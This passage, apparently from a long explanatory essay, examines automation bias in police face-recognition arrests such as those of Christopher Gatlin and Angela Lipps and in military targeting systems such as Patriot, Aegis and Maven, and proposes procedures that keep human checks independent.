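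The experiments are only indirect evidence about witnesses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* notes that the earlier studies asked people to compare faces in front of them, while a witness has to recognise a face from memory. It also describes research by Howard and others in which another person's supposed decision biased people much as an algorithm's did. A witness might respond in the same way to a hint from an officer who already believes the match.

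In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon after a face recognition match. Accused of relying only on the software, police said that two witnesses had both picked Dillon from a group of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Jacksonville's sheriff, T. K. Waters, said he would probably throw anyone out of his office who offered a match alone as probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest. His rule is sensible, but it protects people less than it seems to if the extra evidence is a witness's choice of the photograph that the software found.

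### Christopher Gatlin

On 7 December 2020, men beat a security guard at a railway station in St. Louis County, Missouri, and left him with a brain injury. He repeatedly told police that he could not remember them. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* uses a federal court record to recount what followed.

Detectives searched a regional database of more than 250,000 mugshots using a security camera image. The image was blurry and taken from above at a distance, and a hood and medical mask hid much of the face. The system's user manual warned that it needed a high-quality picture to return likely candidates. The system still returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, and nothing else connected him to the attack.

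Eight months after the attack, officers showed the victim six photographs. He said again that his memory was poor. Body camera footage shows he first favored another man, then wavered between that man and Gatlin. An officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing, and the victim eventually chose Gatlin. Police used his choice as evidence against Gatlin, who spent about 17 months in jail because he could not pay a $75,000 bond.

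The victim's first inclination was a reason to doubt the match, and the officer's prompting helped remove that reason. In February 2024, after Gatlin's lawyers obtained the footage, a judge excluded the identification because officers had not followed accepted procedure. The charges ended the next month. In his lawsuit, Gatlin also blames Amazon, which he says supplied the recognition software. Amazon replies that its terms forbid police from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it does not know how St. Louis police used the product.

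The arrest also depended on the detectives, who knew that the picture was poor and the victim's memory unreliable but still treated his choice as confirmation of the software's match. If they discounted those problems because they believed the match, they showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, but the detectives may simply have wanted to close the case.

### Angela Lipps

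In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police had a photograph from one of the fake cards run through Clearview AI, a commercial face search system, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dismissed the charges.

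Lipps's complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that Fargo's detective sought a warrant without corroborating the match. She lived about 1,200 miles away and had never been to North Dakota, and no bank witness had identified her. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* adds that she has a neck tattoo, unlike the woman in the security footage. Bank records eventually showed that she was in Tennessee at the times of the thefts.

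Fargo's police and city government acknowledged errors in March 2026. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian summary of an ABC News report, the former police chief said officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage. It had analysed only the picture on the card. Officers therefore thought the software had made a comparison they still needed to make, much as some staff expected Maven to find outdated records.

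The former chief also noted that the person pictured on a fake card is not necessarily the person who used it. If the thief had copied a picture of Lipps, the software could have matched the photograph correctly. A better algorithm would not have helped in that case, because the police needed to identify the woman at the bank.

West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, so the software is a poor excuse for the arrest. Fargo's detective showed weak automation bias if he never compared Lipps with the footage, and strong automation bias if, as the complaint suggests, he noticed the differences and sought the warrant anyway. These remain allegations against him, although the city's admission supports the main point that police made serious errors.

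### The number of known cases

By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American research group, had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States from face recognition matches. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* had described one woman's case and at least 13 others, and Biometric Update called Dillon's case the fifteenth. Most of the people in these cases were black, though Dillon is white.

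Sixteen is a minimum. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says some police intentionally avoid recording their use of AI, and someone who accepts a plea deal may never learn that software selected them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many correct arrests followed. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports three wrongful arrests in Detroit. After policy changes and a 2024 settlement, the city's police ran 91 per cent fewer searches than in 2023.

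Courts have begun to address arrests based on a face recognition match alone. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. According to the complaint, department policy already allowed officers to use matches only as leads.

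### Live face recognition in London

Live face recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and alerts officers when one resembles someone on a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts the false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent of faces. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four.

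As with Patriot's missile symbols, the share of alerts that are wrong is the more useful figure. The cameras led to 962 arrests that year. About 1 per cent of alerts were false if every correct alert led to an arrest, and a smaller share if some did not.

These figures do not apply to searches for unknown suspects. If the watchlist holds 10,000 faces, ten false alerts among three million passers-by amount to about one in 3 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 10 million faces would produce a false match about once in 300 searches, but only if the picture were as good and the software were allowed to return no match. In live use, the person is also present, so officers can compare the face in front of them with the watchlist photograph and ask for identification, whereas Lipps's bank records took months to clear her.

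Low false alert rates also depend on how an organisation uses the technology. NIST cites a finding by the US Federal Trade Commission that the system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid produced thousands of false matches.

Eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were black and the system treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about 5 per cent of the time. If a quarter were black, the chance would be about 1 in 2,400. The imbalance could come from the algorithm, but a watchlist with many black people on it would also give the software more chances to make this kind of error.

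Arrest figures give the police a strong case for live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved people suspected of violence against women and girls. Of more than 1,400 people arrested since the programme began, more than 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. By 2026, the total had passed 2,100, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, which reports 12 false alerts for the previous year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects to scanning millions of people at all, an objection that better accuracy would not address.

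The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. Police arrested more than 170 people during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier. Arresting that many wanted people could plausibly have helped, but crime might have fallen without the cameras, and estimating their effect would require a comparison with similar areas.

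## Procedures and designs that keep checks independent

An independent check is a judgment whose errors do not come from the source it is checking. West Fargo's police made one when they declined to seek charges against Angela Lipps because only the software's match connected her to the thefts. Armed forces and police can build such checks into their procedures, displays and software, so that the checks don't depend on someone thinking of them at the time.

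### Patriot and Aegis doctrine

Patriot and Aegis have much the same automatic functions, but the US Army and Navy have used them differently. Army guidance from 2002, cited by Kahn and colleagues, made automatic engagement Patriot's default setting, and critics said that crews trained with rote drills and got little practice in judgment. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on. Its 1991 manual warned that the IFF equipment might be at fault.

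Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and conclude that neither prevents every accident. The comparison cannot show which is safer, because each service has had only a few known disasters and a ballistic missile gives a Patriot crew much less time than an approaching aircraft gives a ship. The manuals are also old. A month after the comparison appeared, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet, and investigators criticised its crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's preference for human decisions evidently had not kept the crew sceptical of that technology.

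Extra staff protect a ship only if they look at different evidence. On the *Vincennes*, three people supported the false report that the aircraft was descending, possibly because they had heard it on the same voice circuit.

### An answer before the machine's label

Operators who must record their own identification before seeing the machine's cannot copy it, so their agreement is much stronger evidence that the identification is correct. In the earlier example, agreement had a likelihood ratio of 81 when the operator judged alone and about 15.5 when the operator copied the machine half the time.

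The officer who decides whether to fire also needs to see the operator's first answer. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they received advice, but by the rough estimate given earlier, even the cadets then switched to the AI's wrong label often enough to nearly halve the value of their agreement. A console that passes on only the revised answer therefore loses much of the benefit of answering first. Showing both answers lets the officer see that the operator changed their mind.

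The aircraft experiments do not measure how much it helps people to judge before seeing the AI's answer, because no group saw that answer first. The closest evidence is observational. Shi and colleagues found that people who had seen a model's suggestions did worse than unaided people on the questions the model got wrong.

The main drawback is the delay. Fifteen seconds is a quarter of the time the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado, and a cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time. The delay matters less in planned strikes. Two minutes of unaided judgment on each of 1,000 buildings would take 20 analysts less than two hours. Air-defence crews could at least work this way in exercises, which would show commanders how many of the machine's errors the crews catch on their own.

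### Evidence, source and age on the display

A single symbol on a display can hide a duplicated report, a conflict between sensors or a record that nobody has checked for years. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An analyst could not inspect them all for every target, but the display could show each label's source, the age of its evidence and the strongest evidence against it.

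The most useful date to show for a building is the date someone last confirmed its function from new evidence. A display that gave only the date of the last review would have made the Minab record look more current each time someone reopened it and left it unchanged. A recent picture beside the label would also have helped. The Los Angeles Times reports that a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But a display can't show notes held in a system it isn't connected to, as was the case with the analyst's 2019 remarks.

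On a warship, the same principle would mean showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending as well as its current altitude. Rogers's adviser on the *Vincennes* would have had to watch his readout for several seconds to see that the airliner was climbing, but with an upward arrow beside the track, he could have seen it at a glance.

More information can also make a display harder to read. When ice on Air France Flight 447 made its speed readings inconsistent in 2009, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed the crash partly to a flurry of warnings that made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening. Showing a number beside a label does not always help either. In Mueller and colleagues' face-matching experiments, seeing the software's similarity score did not make people more accurate.

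### A reviewer with different data

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how agreement between reports misled him when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

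Ramos does not explain why the reports agreed. The snipers and gunners may have been watching the same movement, and the intercepts had given everyone a reason to expect the enemy. If so, a third team looking at the same place would have added little. A report of where the other platoons were might have added more, because it would have come from a different source and answered a different question. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

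Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. This would prevent hasty approvals but would help little if every stage relied on the same target folder. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. Four reviewers who each compare the folder with the database it came from will miss all ten. A single review against recent satellite images will miss only two if it detects 80 per cent of the changes. Checking all 1,000 records against images, at ten minutes each, would take 20 analysts a little over eight hours.

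The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could have provided this kind of check, because they mapped where civilians were and did not start from a target's military classification. Their review had become routine in recent years but was never compulsory. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. A compulsory review would have required someone to ask who was using the buildings, although it is unclear whether this would have saved the school.

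### Searching for reasons a target is wrong

Software can also look for evidence against a target. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. 72news.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting adds that the command made dozens of adjustments to Maven and brought in new open sources to track where civilians are.

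Such a tool looks for evidence against a label instead of evidence for it. A search for support for the label "naval base" will find decades of records about the base, while a search for signs of a school at the same coordinates may find a business listing or a playground. The tool must search outside the original database because an outdated record can still be internally consistent.

Public accounts mention no independent test of Palantir's tool. The phrase "some anomalies" does not specify how many bad targets the tool missed or how many sound ones it flagged, and both numbers matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the tool flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the sound ones. Staff will receive about 58 flags, of which 50 are false. At half an hour each, checking them all takes 29 hours, which is little work for removing eight wrong targets. But staff who find six false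 flags for every true one may begin to dismiss them. Two wrong targets would also go unflagged, so the lack of a flag does not show that a target is sound.

Testers could measure this by adding outdated records to an old target list and counting how many the tool finds. They would also need to test it against deliberate deception. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy may feed misleading inputs to such systems. An enemy could, for example, list a command post as a clinic. A flag should therefore pause a strike until someone has investigated, but it should not automatically remove the target. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab remains high.

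### Faulty IFF and broken links

The watch on the *Gettysburg* did not know that the ship's IFF was failing. A rule could forbid the crew to treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy while the IFF is unreliable. In the earlier example, a missing reply raised the chance of a missile from 10 to 69 per cent if the IFF worked, but left it at 10 per cent if the IFF had failed. If a mistaken shot and a missed missile are equally bad, the crew should fire only when the chance is above 50 per cent, so knowing about the fault would change the decision from firing to holding fire.

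A complete ban on firing would be too strict, because the Houthis had launched real anti-ship missiles that evening. A workable rule would let the crew fire if they had other evidence, such as a speed that no friendly jet could reach. This rule would not settle every case. If missing a missile is ten times worse than mistakenly shooting at a friendly jet, the threshold for firing falls to about 9 per cent, so even a 10 per cent chance that the contact is a missile would justify firing. The best protection then is to reduce the number of unidentified friendly jets, for instance by giving the ship their return times and routes.

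The rule also depends on someone noticing the fault. Software could test for one by repeatedly querying aircraft the crew already knows are friendly. If 95 per cent of friendly transponders answer when the ship's equipment works, and they fail independently, the chance that three known friends all fail to answer is about 1 in 8,000. If that happens, the console should mark every missing reply as unreliable and keep the mark through the change of watch.

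The Aviationist reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis after the shootdown. The same article says investigators found that no mechanical failure contributed to the event, but it also lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the surveillance aircraft's radar. The investigators may have meant "mechanical" narrowly, or thought a competent crew could have worked around the faults. Public accounts mention no independent test of the Aegis repairs either. A useful test would repeat the circumstances of the shootdown, with intermittent IFF, jets returning to the carrier and a new watch taking over.

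A faulty communications link needs a different rule, because a refusal may not get through. Iran's procedure already required the operator outside Tehran to hold fire unless he had approval, but by Iran's account he fired without it. The launcher could have enforced the rule by staying locked until the coordination centre sent a code. But if a missile had been coming and the link had failed, the lock would have left the crew unable to defend themselves or the city.

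### Alerts that expire

A commander who withdraws an alert should use the same channels and alarm that announced it, and each crew should have to acknowledge the message. Someone who heard the warning over a loudspeaker may never notice a line of text cancelling it. Acknowledgements also show headquarters which units it has not reached.

Alerts could also expire unless someone renews them. If a cruise missile would take about 35 minutes to arrive, a warning of its launch might lapse after 45. A false alert now stays in force when crews hear nothing more, but under this rule it would end. A true alert could also lapse if a communications link failed during a long attack, so crews would need to know whether the link was still working.

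Both measures add messages to a network that may already be overloaded, as Tehran's may have been. Researchers could test them in a simulator by giving crews a false alert, withdrawing it in different ways, and counting how many harmless aircraft each crew fires at afterwards.

### Line-ups that don't repeat the search

Police can keep a witness's judgment more independent by looking for other evidence against the candidate before they arrange a photo line-up. If the software's match is the only reason for suspicion, the line-up mostly tests whether the software found someone who looks like the offender. Bank records cleared Lipps, but only after months in custody.

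The other photographs in a line-up also affect how much a witness's choice tells police. Suppose a witness picks the offender 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If an innocent candidate resembles the offender much more than the other five people do, the witness might pick him 40 per cent of the time. Picking the candidate then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If police choose five others who look just as similar to the offender, a witness who still picks someone 60 per cent of the time will pick the innocent candidate only 10 per cent of the time. The harder line-up might also reduce correct choices to 50 per cent, so witnesses would miss more offenders, but the likelihood ratio would still rise to 5.

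An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect should run the line-up and record the witness's first reaction. In Christopher Gatlin's case, this would have prevented an officer from steering the injured security guard towards Gatlin's photograph, and would have put on record that the guard first favoured another man. These rules will leave some crimes unsolved when police have only a blurred picture and a witness with a poor memory.

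### When doubt costs lives

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong labels may also make them reject more correct ones. Suppose an aid gets 990 of 1,000 labels right, and a warning about its errors leads operators to reject half of the wrong labels and 2 per cent of the right ones. They correct 5 errors and introduce about 20. In air defence, some of those 20 could be real missiles that the crew dismisses as false alarms. The warning would still appear successful in a test that measured only how often people rejected wrong labels.

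In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives an example in which human control makes accidents more likely. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle better than they can. The pilots watch the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. Kahn argues that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security and can further burden people already under stress.

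The catapult example supports automation where engineers know the correct response and can test it repeatedly, but identifying a stranger under fire is harder. Ramos would keep people in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. But Patriot shot down the Tornado in the air, and the *Gettysburg* fired over the Red Sea, so an uncluttered background did not make identification safe in either case.

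Explanations can also make operators more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made personnel readier to approve the software's strikes. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time. Without explanations, operators accept 80 per cent of its correct labels and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95 and 60 per cent. Their overall accuracy improves from 78 to nearly 90 per cent, but the number of wrong labels they accept rises from 40 to 60 in every 1,000. Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how the harm of missing a target compares with the harm of striking a school.

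Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. These records would help investigators, and could help operators if the records cite evidence that someone can check. But a fluent explanation based on outdated information would only make that information more convincing.

Training has similar limits. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards, so that users understand what a system can do, and regular policy reviews as the technology changes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators, commanders and technical staff trained on failure modes. These proposals are sensible but neither work tests them, and the cadet experiment found little sign that knowledge of AI protected people. Practice in recognising real aircraft may do more, because an operator who cannot read the evidence has no good basis for overruling the machine.

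Reminders are a weaker substitute for training. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. The update included no training, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. Kahn and colleagues report that US regulators began investigating the update four months later, and that its effect was still unclear.

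### What official rules require

The laws of war already require armed forces to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The Los Angeles Times reports that UN investigators concluded the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the Minab target. This duty applies whether or not AI helped choose the target, but it does not prescribe a method such as a second reviewer or a recent photograph.

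The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's new capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updated definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

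Rosen and Anderson-Samways identify a larger gap in the directive, which covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets, apparently on the assumption that a person still decides. They propose extending it to these systems and making a named person accountable for each engagement that relies on them. Such accountability might encourage officers to check more carefully, but it could also make them afraid to overrule the software.

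American targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. A revision approved in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person monitoring such a system could approve an attack by failing to stop it, which makes omission errors more dangerous. The revision also anticipates that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and includes new material on reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon has not released it. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

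Kahn points out that two international texts mention automation bias directly. One is the American-led, non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Its recommendations to states include training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The other is the draft text that a UN group of government experts has been working on in its talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

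Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, those experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference gave them two more years to develop it and recommend a legal form. Most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

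The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The talks concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. These could include Patriot in its automatic mode, depending on the final wording, but probably not the weapons used in the Minab strike, because people approved the target.
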